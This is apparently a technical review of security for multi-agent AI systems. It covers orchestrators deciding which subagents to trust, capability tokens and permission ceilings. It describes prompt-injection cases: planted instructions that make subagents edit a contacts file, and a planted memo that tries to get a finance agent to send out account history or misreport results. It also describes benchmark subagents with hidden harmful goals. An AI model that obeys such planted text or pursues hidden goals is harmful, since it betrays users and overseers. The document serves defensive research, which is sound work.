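Results are easier to accept when there is a definite way to test them. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator may delegate a task only if somebody can precisely verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available test, such as a formal proof or an automated test of a program.

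For the clerk, "sort out our suppliers" fails this condition. "List every invoice in this table whose due date has passed" meets it, because a database query can confirm the list. The rule could improve safety, because an orchestrator that can check the work needs less trust in whoever did it. But it is a design proposal, and the paper includes no experiment that tests it.

Some tasks can't be fully broken down into parts that a test can verify. The paper's example of a subjective task is designing a compelling logo. An orchestrator can verify the file format and colours, but no set of such tests can establish that the logo is compelling. For these tasks, the paper falls back on human judgment and dispute procedures.

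Errors may also surface long after the orchestrator has accepted the work. The proposed remedy is to lower the agent's reputation retrospectively, which may discourage carelessness but doesn't reverse a payment.

Harm can also appear only when the results of separate subtasks are combined. Tomašev and colleagues worry about people who split a forbidden project into parts that look harmless, but the same thing can happen by accident. For example, one subagent might correctly compile a list of staff and another a list of medical absences, and the combined spreadsheet would reveal something that neither list did. Dividing work into smaller subtasks makes each one easier to check but increases the number of combinations that nobody has checked.

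The rule also tests only the outcome that the orchestrator asked for, so it can miss other things a subagent does along the way. In one of Mao and colleagues' runs, a user asked for a market summary based on a local web page, which contained a planted instruction to alter a phone number in a contacts file. The subagent wrote a good summary and also changed the number. The orchestrator accepted the summary, and no subagent checked the contacts. Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process as well as the result for critical tasks, but that requires someone to decide which side effects to look for.

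This verification takes time and money. According to the paper, the overhead can exceed the value of a short, predictable, low-stakes job, so an agent may as well do such a job directly. The paper also describes a central orchestrator as a single point of failure.

### What happens when one subagent is unsafe

Mao and colleagues built a benchmark, TrustFork, to test how well a free orchestrator decides which subagents to believe. Each of its 1,890 tasks gives the orchestrator four subagents. One is dangerous because its private goal leads it to disregard risks, pursue an attacker's aim or try to gain control of the work. The other three serve the user. The orchestrator cannot touch the files itself, so it must choose a subagent to make each change.

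The researchers ran eight models as orchestrators in OpenCode and four in each of OpenClaw and Pi, for 16 systems in all. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required.

In runs where evidence contradicted the dangerous advice, the orchestrators still adopted it or let it govern an action 72.0% of the time. This figure is an unweighted average of 16 rates, not a share of all runs. The rates range from 48.0% to 100.0%, and some may rest on few cases. Every task included a dangerous subagent by design, so the figure does not measure how often orchestrators go wrong in ordinary use.

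Consulting more subagents gave only limited protection against dangerous advice. Mao and colleagues examined tasks in the eight OpenCode systems where the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and one had recommended something dangerous. A safer response was available in 84.0% of these tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Compared with letting the orchestrator choose how many subagents to ask, consulting all four cut the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share of tasks in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. The additional answers brought more evidence against the dangerous advice, but also more that seemed to support it.

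The timing of a correction appears to matter a great deal. When contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came afterwards. Timing was not randomized, so part of this gap may reflect the kind of task or the skill of the orchestrator. But timing also matters directly, because once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

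The harness also affected how often the orchestrator saw a safer response that it could take into account. Even when the harness had started every subagent the orchestrator requested, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks and only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks.

### Labels that change who gets the work

TrustFork also varied each subagent's displayed identity, the name or label that the orchestrator sees. Depending on the task, labels showed the subagent's model, its tier (top-end or cheaper) or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. Some labels were true and others were false, and some tasks hid them.

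The OpenCode orchestrators obtained the dangerous subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels also increased the share of tasks in which the dangerous response governed execution, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Swapping two subagents' model names raised the share of tasks in which the dangerous one received work from 64.2% to 79.1%.

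The labels may not explain the whole difference, because each combination of settings was assigned a set of underlying models, and the paper's side-by-side examples change that set along with the label. Still, the difference in who received work appeared in all eight systems for both family and model labels, which would be surprising if the labels had no effect.

Mao and colleagues then tested three defences, with Minimax-M3 as the only orchestrator: hiding the identity labels, guaranteeing that the labels were true (attestation), and requiring a fresh check before each action that changed anything. Hiding the labels worked most consistently, improving 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses. The scores for harm at the end of the task, which run from 0 for a safe result to 100 for severe, lasting damage, are less encouraging.

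| Harness | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

None of the defences reduced final harm in all three harnesses, and attestation increased it in every one. Attestation proved which model a subagent was running, but the danger came from the private goal the model had received. Verifying the identity of a subagent with a bad goal just makes it more convincing. Verified identity is not evidence that a subagent's advice is sound, though it has other uses, such as establishing who is responsible.

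The check before acting may have done little because the same subagent did both the checking and the acting. The rule blocked a subagent from changing anything until it had completed an approved read-only check. A subagent with a dangerous goal could satisfy the rule by reading a file and then carrying on.

These results depend heavily on a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judged the runs. Human experts rescored 96 of them without seeing its verdicts. The model matched the experts' final judgments 92.7% of the time on whether the dangerous subagent had kept control despite contradicting evidence. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. This is respectable, but judging errors could still affect the smaller differences between defences. The judge scored the subagents' answers without seeing their identities, but it saw the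 displayed labels when it assessed how the orchestrator had assigned authority, and those labels might have swayed it if they sway orchestrators.

Subagents did not always keep to their roles, even when the orchestrator had chosen those roles well. In one Pi run, GPT-5.6-Sol asked a subagent only to read a contacts file and list its contents. The subagent first followed a planted instruction in its memory and edited a phone number. A second subagent noticed that the number looked odd, but the orchestrator passed on the altered version and never restored the file. Only the orchestrator's instruction limited the first subagent to reading, and that subagent still had a tool that could write.

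## Capability tokens: narrow permissions that can be checked and passed on

A capability token limits an agent through its credential instead of its instructions. If the subagent that changed the phone number had held only a token for reading contacts, the system storing the file would have rejected the edit, no matter what planted text the subagent had read.

### Access lists and tokens

Most systems store permissions with the resource. An accounting system, for example, keeps an access control list of what each person or program may do and looks up the sender whenever a request arrives. In a capability system, the requester holds the permission as a token and presents it with the request. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, present both as views of one table, in which each row is a resource's access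 list and each column is an agent's set of capabilities.

The two views contain the same permissions, but the system checks them differently. With an access list, the request names a resource, and the system considers every permission the sender has. With a token, the sender must specify the permission it is using, which Hardy's compiler could not do.

*Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville's article for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, gives an example from the security researcher Alan Karp. Alice asks a backup service to copy file X to location Y. The service has broad permissions of its own, so if Alice names location Z instead, it may overwrite Z even though she has no right to write there. With capabilities, Alice sends one token for reading X and another for updating Y, and the service uses only the tokens she sends. She has no token for Z, so she can't get the service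 to overwrite it.

A single token for reading the invoice table gives the clerk's agent the same protection, but only if the agent has no other route to the bank account. If the agent also keeps the clerk's login, the token doesn't restrict what it can do.

Tokens also suit subagents that exist for only a few minutes. With access lists, somebody must add each new subagent to the list of every resource it needs and remove it afterwards. An orchestrator that holds a token can instead pass on a narrower version, provided the subagent cannot widen it.

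### Macaroons: adding limits without asking the issuer

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) solved that problem for web services in *Macaroons*. Their credential, the macaroon, lets any holder add restrictions without contacting the service that issued it, and no later holder can remove those restrictions.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose the accounting system has a secret root key K and issues the orchestrator a macaroon with the identifier 7301. The macaroon contains the identifier and this code:

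s₀ = HMAC(K, "7301")

The orchestrator wants a subagent to read invoices until five o'clock and do nothing else. It adds two conditions, called caveats, and each time uses the previous code as the key for the next one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 17:00")

The subagent receives the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add a third caveat using s₂ as the key. Removing the time limit would require s₁, which it cannot compute from s₂.

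When the subagent makes a request, the accounting system starts from K, repeats the calculation over the listed caveats and compares the result with s₂. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding "time < 19:00" would gain the subagent nothing. The chain of codes therefore enforces attenuation, meaning that each holder can narrow the permission but not widen it.

A macaroon can also include a third-party caveat, which requires fresh proof from another service. For example, the orchestrator could require a fraud-screening service to approve each payment, even if the accounting system has no direct relationship with that service.

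The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them, because checking requires the root key and anyone with that key could also alter the caveats. A subagent or outside auditor therefore cannot tell whether a macaroon is genuine. Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal uses public-key signatures instead. The issuer signs each token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot create a new one.

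### Theft, spending and revocation

A macaroon is a bearer credential, so it works for whoever presents it. An injected instruction may cause a model to leak such a credential, for example by copying it into an email. Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping tokens and keys in a separate module that the model cannot read.

Another defence is to make a stolen token useless without a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines an internet standard for this, RFC 9449. The client, here the software that runs the agent, creates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private key to itself. The server that issues the token binds it to the public key. With each request, the client sends the token and a newly signed proof that covers the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.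 A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a new proof. A stolen proof works only for the same address and type of request, and servers should accept it only briefly. They can also reject a proof if they have already seen its number.

DPoP offers less protection when someone has misled the agent. The standard warns that an attacker who can run code inside the client can make it sign new proofs. Prompt injection can have much the same effect without any code, because the client will sign a proof for the attacker's payment just as it would for the clerk's. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the message, which is where the payee and amount would usually appear in a payment request. The standard relies on the encrypted connection to protect those.

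Expiry times and call budgets limit what a thief or a misled agent can do with a token. A server can check an expiry time with only a clock. To enforce a call budget, the number of times a token may be used, servers must share a count of its uses. Otherwise, two servers could each accept the same single-use token.

Revocation, which means cancelling a token before it expires, also needs current information. The signature on a revoked token is still valid, so a server that checks only the signature will accept it. Subramanian and Sengupta call revocation extremely hard or even impossible when the receiver checks everything offline, and they consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases.

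Birgisson and colleagues list four approaches to revocation: very short lifetimes, conditions that require fresh evidence, an outside record such as a revocation list, and authority split across several credentials that the holder must gather again. With short lifetimes, servers can skip the online status check, but those that do will accept a revoked token until it expires. For example, a 30-second token revoked after five seconds would still work for another 25 seconds.

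### One payment through AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines most of these ideas in a system that sits between an AI agent and its MCP tools. For each tool call the agent proposes, a policy engine decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway checks that token before forwarding the call, both without using a language model.

Suppose the clerk writes, "Pay invoice 1042 from the paper supplier: £600 to account 4471." The agent checks the bank balance, then proposes a call to the payment tool and declares its intent as "pay_bill". The policy engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

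1. The agent is not in a sandbox, where AgentCap confines agents after repeated anomalies.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. The sensitive arguments have an acceptable origin.
4. The declared intent is on the list for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score, a number based on its earlier conduct, meets the tool's threshold.
6. The agent already holds valid tokens for any prerequisite steps in this session, which here means checking the balance.
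7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

If every condition holds, the engine signs a token with thirteen fields. The policy values below are from the paper's sample banking policy, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | Value for this payment |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | T-58 |
| Agent | Supervisor 1 |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Bank account transfers |
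| Declared intent | pay_bill |
| Session | The clerk's current session |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 10:00:00 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Balance check |
| Forbidden-combination groups | Financial writes |
| Audit reference | The record of this decision |

The origin check in condition 3 is the main defence against a false account number. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of emails. AgentCap records where each value came from. Account 4471 appears in the clerk's message, so it passes. If a planted line in an email changed the account to 9902, that number would appear only in untrusted text, and the engine would refuse the token. An account number that appears in both trusted and untrusted sources still passes.

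The sample policy applies this check only to the recipient, so a planted line could still change £600 to £6,000. The policy language has no setting for a maximum sum, since its "budget" counts calls, not money. If a policy author added the amount to the list of sensitive arguments, the engine would refuse an amount that came only from an email.

The token also has no field for the payee or the amount. The engine checks the payee before it issues the token, but the gateway checks only the token's action and resource against the call it receives. This is safe as long as that call is the one the engine examined. Including a fingerprint of the call's arguments in the token would guarantee this.

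### Passing the payment to a worker

The supervisor can now delegate the payment to a worker agent by signing a child token. AgentCap accepts the child only if all of these hold:

- the action and the resource are the same as the parent's;
- the call budget and the expiry time are no greater than the parent's;
- the remaining depth, meaning how many more times an agent may pass the token on, is strictly smaller.

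Suppose the supervisor's token has a remaining depth of 3, and the supervisor tries two versions of the handover.

| | Supervisor's token | Valid child | Refused child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and resource | Write, transfers | Write, transfers | Write, transfers |
| Call budget | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Expiry | 10:00:30 | 10:00:20 | 10:00:20 |
| Remaining depth | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the refused version, the supervisor tells the worker to pay two more overdue invoices as well. The supervisor's instruction carries no more authority than its token, which has a budget of 1, so it cannot give the worker a budget of 3.

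Every chain must end because depth strictly decreases at each step. Before the gateway forwards the worker's call, it follows the chain back to the original token. It checks the signature, the narrowing and the revocation status at each step, and finally the policy engine's signature. The policy must also permit each type of handover. The sample policy lets supervisors delegate to workers, but a worker would need a further rule to pass the token to another worker.

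The delegation rule compares each child with its parent but doesn't limit the children's combined total. A supervisor with a budget of one call could give three workers a budget of one call each, and every chain would satisfy the rule. To prevent three payments, the gateway would have to count all three workers' calls together. Money budgets have the same problem. In an example from Subramanian and Sengupta, a user gives a travel coordinator a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator passes $1,500 of it to a flight agent. Four agents with $1,500 each would each be within the coordinator's limit, but together they could spend $6,000.

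AgentCap's delegation is also less flexible than a macaroon's. The action and resource must stay the same, so the supervisor cannot turn a token for all transfers into one for a single supplier. A macaroon holder could do that by adding a caveat.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies delegated permissions to coding agents through a system called CapScope. It runs on Pi, the harness in which the subagent altered the phone number. To delegate, an agent must state the subagent's role, its task and the permissions it should receive. The software grants those permissions only within a limit it set before the agent read any project files or tool output.

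### What the tests found

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap on two benchmarks. They used 97 clean tasks and 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo. They also used 1,054 attacked tasks from InjecAgent, which plants attacks in tool results, and built 51 clean tasks from its material.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | Fall in clean tasks completed |
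|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 2.0 points |

The reductions in attack success are large. The drop in performance on clean tasks is harder to judge because it comes from very few tasks. The 7.2-point fall on AgentDojo is seven tasks out of 97, and the 2.0-point fall on InjecAgent is one task out of 51. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. On attacked tasks, the agents' completion rate for the user's own work fell by at most 4.18 points, and it rose slightly with GPT-4o on AgentDojo.

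GPT-4o's remaining failures show that the policies had holes, despite the two zeros. Some attacks aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used an argument that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or brought in a false value through a field it had not labelled as untrusted. Attacks that exploited these holes failed against GPT-5.4, but a better attack might succeed. The researchers list tests against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defence, as future work.

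The researchers wrote the policies by hand and froze them before the tests, with no rules about particular attack strings. But they worked from descriptions of the users' tasks as well as the tools, so they knew what legitimate requests would look like. A company would lack this advantage because it has to write its policy before it sees future requests.

A smaller controlled test supports the design itself. In one scenario, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only expiry times and call budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Those two limits cap the damage, but they apply equally to an attacker's calls and the clerk's. Checking a three-level delegation chain typically took about 0.15 milliseconds, so speed is not a serious obstacle.

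### Who writes the policy

The most practical objection to capability tokens is that somebody must decide what each one permits, and even specialists make mistakes. AgentCap's program for checking policies found an error in the researchers' own customer-service policy, which had only eight capabilities. Two rules conflicted, so no agent could have obtained permission to delete a customer. That error was safe, but the opposite error would leave a dangerous permission available, and people might not notice until an agent used it.

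In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the clerk's request and writes rules about tools and their arguments, such as allowing a payment only if the recipient is 4471 and the amount is at most £600. Ordinary software then enforces the rules. After the agent receives new information, the model may propose revised rules. A solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, checks whether the new rules would allow any tool call that the old ones would not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

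On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In those tests, the system automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, so the results mostly measure how well the model writes policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

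*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a policy update could loosen the limits after the agent reads a malicious tool result. The solver can detect the loosening, but someone still has to refuse the update, and people who approve most of the prompts they see may not do so.

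Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared the two systems using GPT-4o and the same 949 attacks. Progent let through about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed less work:

| | AgentCap | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks completed | 78.35% | 68.04% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 74.88% | 59.64% |

Progent's policies often allowed only the values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The comparison isn't quite even, because a model wrote Progent's policies during the run, while researchers wrote AgentCap's by hand. That may explain part of AgentCap's lead.

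*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses an agent's permissions without handwritten rules or a model's judgment. It starts from OAuth scopes, the named permissions that services such as Gmail already publish. Each scope allows a set of operations, and its weight rises with the number it allows. MiniScope finds the operations that the agent's plan needs and chooses the scopes that cover them all with the lowest total weight. It then prompts the user to allow those scopes, either once, for the session, or always.

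This is a standard optimisation problem, and solving it and checking permissions added only 1% to 6% to running time. Given the same problem, leading commercial language models found MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. MiniScope is right by definition in this comparison because its own costs determine the correct answer. The method also exposed excessive permissions in real products. At the time of the study, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails.

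"Least privilege" is less exact in MiniScope than the method suggests. MiniScope treats two Google Calendar scopes as equivalent because they allow the same operations, even though one covers public events and the other covers events the user owns. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss whether its best answer is unique. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one branch of the permission hierarchy, so the choice between two adequate sets of permissions may depend on how the designer weights the permissions.

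The larger limitation is that a scope covers a kind of operation, so an agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope does not protect against misuse within a granted scope. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes permissions for the specific operation that a request implies, including its arguments. It reports that its system, PAuth, allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call in the paper's own benchmark. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that turning a request into permissions can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. It recommends that tests also measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users.

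### When a permitted call is still wrong

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that developers often confuse giving an agent a tool with authorising each use of it. "Capability" here means a tool available to the agent, which is looser than a token for a named action and resource. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of the agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's toolkit. By default, none of them checked the values in a call against a policy before running it. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

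Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, checks each call against a list of approved tools, lists of approved values and a maximum sum. It also requires a key that prevents the same payment from running twice, and it refuses any call that fails a check. In a demonstration, LangChain's default code changed a payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. An attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorised attempts in 40 rounds, and all failed. This trial was small and used only one attacker, but AgentCap's tests included no adaptive attacker.

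Small errors in such checks can matter. An earlier ScopeGate prototype accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN", the computing value for "not a number". The software checked whether the amount exceeded the maximum, and NaN never counts as greater than any number.

This objection is strong against tokens that cover a whole tool, but much weaker against tokens that also restrict the arguments passed to it. Hardy's original capability identified one particular file. A token that permits only a payment of up to £600 to account 4471 answers Mellafe Zuvic's objection, as long as some part of the system checks the amount and account when the call runs.

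Mellafe Zuvic and Progent's designers disagree more fundamentally about whether a model may write the policy. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of it should come from a model's output, even indirectly, because an injection that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule used to check it. Progent reduces that risk by having its model write the first policy from the user's request alone. The stricter position seems right for payments, where a company can keep a list of approved suppliers, but it would be hard to apply to an agent whose work changes with every request.

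Fixed policies also have trouble with a call that is valid but unwanted. Suppose the clerk asks only for a list of overdue invoices, and the agent decides to pay one. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is correct, so ScopeGate would allow the payment. AgentCap might also allow it, because the model declares its own intent and the payee would pass the origin check if the policy treated the invoice table as trusted. Progent has an advantage here, because a policy written for "list the overdue invoices" should not include payments. Without such a policy, the system needs something like an action classifier to detect that the clerk never asked for the payment.

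### Combinations and needs that nobody foresaw

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Deville reports that Dmitri Zagidulin, who co-chairs the foundation's working group on AI agents, worries that an agent might get read permission from one source and write permission from another, then combine them in a way neither intended. AgentCap's seventh condition can prevent this within one session and under one policy. It does not help when two companies issue the tokens separately, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run systems to future work. Zagidulin connects the problem to the lack of agent identifiers, without which neither company can easily tell that the same agent holds both tokens.

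Other permissions cannot be specified in advance. In another of Deville's examples, an agent books a rental car to match a flight, and the flight then becomes unavailable. The agent needs to cancel the car, but nobody could have issued a token for that booking before it existed. Permission to cancel any booking would be far too broad. Deville proposes that the rental company issue a cancellation token with the booking, valid until pickup and only for the agent that made the booking.

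That works when the service can predict what the agent may need next. Otherwise, the agent must ask for more access partway through the task, and very narrow tokens make these requests more frequent. If a person has to approve each one, the system brings back the approval fatigue that led developers to use classifiers.

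## Permissions that shrink while a task runs

A capability token limits a single call, but some sequences of calls do harm that no single call does. Suppose the clerk's agent has permission to read supplier contracts and to email suppliers, and needs both for its work. Once it has read the contracts, it can reveal what one supplier charges in an email to a competitor, which it could not do before reading them.

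In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure in a live agent. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which the user had agreed to limited disclosure. Every action passed its own check, yet in 22 of 60 runs the agent disclosed more in total than the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, the agent still went over the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total of disclosures left no failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Gemma-4 never went over the limit, even without a guard.

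AgentCap forbids risky pairs of permissions in advance. The customer-service policy that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao checked prohibited 6 of the 28 possible pairs, and no agent could have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. But such a ban ignores order, so it can also block an agent that sends a harmless message and then reads something sensitive. A more flexible rule would remove the permission to send only once the agent reads sensitive data.

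### How the Agent Access Model sets a ceiling

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published in August 2026 by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, builds an architecture around that rule. The architecture's unit of control is the task, meaning one run on one job and everything the agent delegates during that run.

Each task starts with a capability ceiling. A person or an authorised system has already written a template that lists the permissions for that kind of job. When the task starts, the access engine, which is software outside the model, keeps only the permissions that every relevant party allows:

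ceiling = template ∩ principal's authority ∩ agent service's authority ∩ resource policy

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". Resource policy covers the rules of whoever owns the data and of the organisation whose account holds it. Suppose the clerk starts a monthly supplier report from a rather generous template:

| Permission | Template | Clerk | Agent service | Resource policy | In the ceiling? |
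|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payroll | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the bank feed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pay suppliers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent never receives the clerk's right to pay suppliers, so it lacks the ambient authority that a borrowed login would give it. The intersection also blocks the payroll access that the template grants by mistake, but only because the clerk doesn't have that access. If a manager with payroll access started the same task, the agent would get it too.

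*Agenra* (2026) uses a related check, in which both the user's permissions and an application-wide ceiling must authorise each effect. Its experiments show that an edit can easily loosen such limits. Raising a report's sending quota disrupted no existing workflow but allowed a second approved send.

The Agent Access Model checks every request against the ceiling. The software that will carry out the request first freezes it, including the recipient and any arguments that affect its scope. The engine authorises the frozen version, and the software runs exactly that version. This protects the body of the request, which a DPoP proof does not cover.

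### Why the data has to wait

During the task, the ceiling can only come down. Silverlock calls the mechanism the Trust Ratchet, where "trust" means what the task may still do and implies no opinion of the model. A policy written beforehand names certain protected events, such as reading a ledger, and lists the permissions that each event removes:

remaining permissions = current permissions − permissions the event removes

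Once a permission is removed, nothing in the task can restore it, and neither can a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposed a similar rule in June, under which an agent that reads a confidential document loses permission to send anything externally for the rest of the session.

The order of events is important. If the harness delivered the protected data first and removed the permissions a second later, the agent could send the data out in between. A subagent might also have a connection open already, or a server might rely on a permission decision it had stored earlier. The Agent Access Model therefore holds the data back:

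1. The harness receives the protected response and keeps it out of the model's context.
2. A central store records the narrower permissions as a new version. It accepts one update at a time, so two subagents working in parallel cannot undo each other's restrictions.
3. The harness cancels or finishes work that began under the old version. Network controls close open connections or authorise them again, and every component clears its stored decisions.
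4. Each enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new version.
5. The harness releases the data to the model.

If one confirmation is missing, the data stays where it is. This prevents a leak, but a fault in one network component can also stop a legitimate task.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* contains computer-checked proofs that support narrowing permissions before the read. The proofs cover a closely related rule, which removes tools when an agent reads untrusted text. If the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before it locks its sending tool, instructions planted in the email can send the secret out before the lock. Locking the tool after the email but before the secret still exposes anything sensitive already in memory. Only locking the tool before reading the email closes both gaps. The proof holds for every plan, but it assumes, among other things,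 that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker learns nothing from timing.

The Agent Access Model shrinks an agent's permissions mainly in response to protected data, so an agent that reads a malicious email first may still have all its tools. Silverlock deals with the memory problem separately. Before a task starts, the system checks the task's prompt, any restored memory and any data from earlier tasks. If nobody has classified those inputs, the task starts with restricted permissions or does not start.

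Work that needs a removed permission has to begin as a new task, with its own authorisation and none of the old context. Protected data may enter the new task only under a classification at least as strict as before, unless an authorised step lowers it. Otherwise, an agent could recover its permissions by restarting and taking the data along. In a similar case in the proofs, a system restores an agent's sending tool while a malicious email is still in the model's context, and the agent leaks data.

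### Enforcement in the harness and the network

Removing a permission has no effect if the agent can bypass the check that enforces it. The Agent Access Model therefore enforces the remaining permissions in both the harness and the network. The harness can distinguish reads from updates and restrict the recipient, but a program the agent starts from the command line might open an internet connection without going through the harness. Network controls can block that connection, as long as all outgoing traffic has to pass through them.

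Those controls usually have much less information than the harness does. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a system for testing coding agents, points out that its network proxy can read a connection's destination but not its contents. Allowing a domain therefore gives the agent access to the whole service behind it. If a company uses one cloud provider for both approved reports and public file sharing, a rule based on the provider's domain may not be able to allow one and block the other.

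*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes giving agents no network access by default. Each permission to send data would name the destination, the type of data and the purpose. An ordinary network filter could enforce the destination, but checking the type of data would require a checkpoint that can read the traffic, and checking the purpose would be even harder.

When the harness limits tools and the network settings limit network access, a fault in one need not loosen the other. But both rely on the same policy and the same record of remaining permissions, so an error in the policy or the record would affect both.

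### A nightly reconciliation

Silverlock illustrates the design with a finance agent that runs every night. The agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team's channel. It can also contact vendor support about certain exceptions.

When the scheduler starts the task, the access engine computes a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. The agent gets a credential for this task only, tied to a key that the harness holds and the model never sees. The agent then requests the settlement report. Policy classes the report as protected, so the harness holds it until every enforcement point has confirmed these changes:

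| Permission | At the start | Once the report is released |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the processor's report | Yes | No |
| Contact vendor support | Yes | No |
| Read the two named ledgers | Yes | Yes |
| Post a fixed-format summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

The agent now reads the ledgers. An attacker has planted an instruction in one of the memos to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to follow it. The original ceiling included the support operation, but the remaining permissions do not, so the harness rejects the call. When the agent tries to connect to the same destination directly, the network blocks the connection. An activity log, written outside the model, records both blocked attempts.

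The agent still has to post its summary, which could also leak the data. A trusted program checks the result against a fixed format that allows only a status and numerical totals, then stores it and returns an identifier. The posting tool writes to a fixed channel and accepts only that identifier, so the agent cannot paste account records into the message.

Silverlock says the design cannot prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker has compromised, an output format that allows too much, or a route that avoids the checkpoints. The design also doesn't ensure that the summary is true. The planted memo could instead have told the agent to report that the ledgers matched, and the agent would still have had every permission it needed to do so.

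The example also shows a drawback of the rule. The support operation exists for exceptions, but the agent would presumably find most of them by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost the operation. A new task that carried the relevant records would normally start restricted too, so a genuine support case would probably need an authorised step to remove or declassify the sensitive details. That may be right for account records, but somebody has to build the step and decide what information it may release.

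### Beyond Zero: a judgment on each action

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) describes Google's approach. It extends BeyondCorp, a model Google introduced in 2014 that checked the user and device behind a request instead of trusting the network it came from. Beyond Zero decides whether to allow each action on each resource, for people as well as agents.

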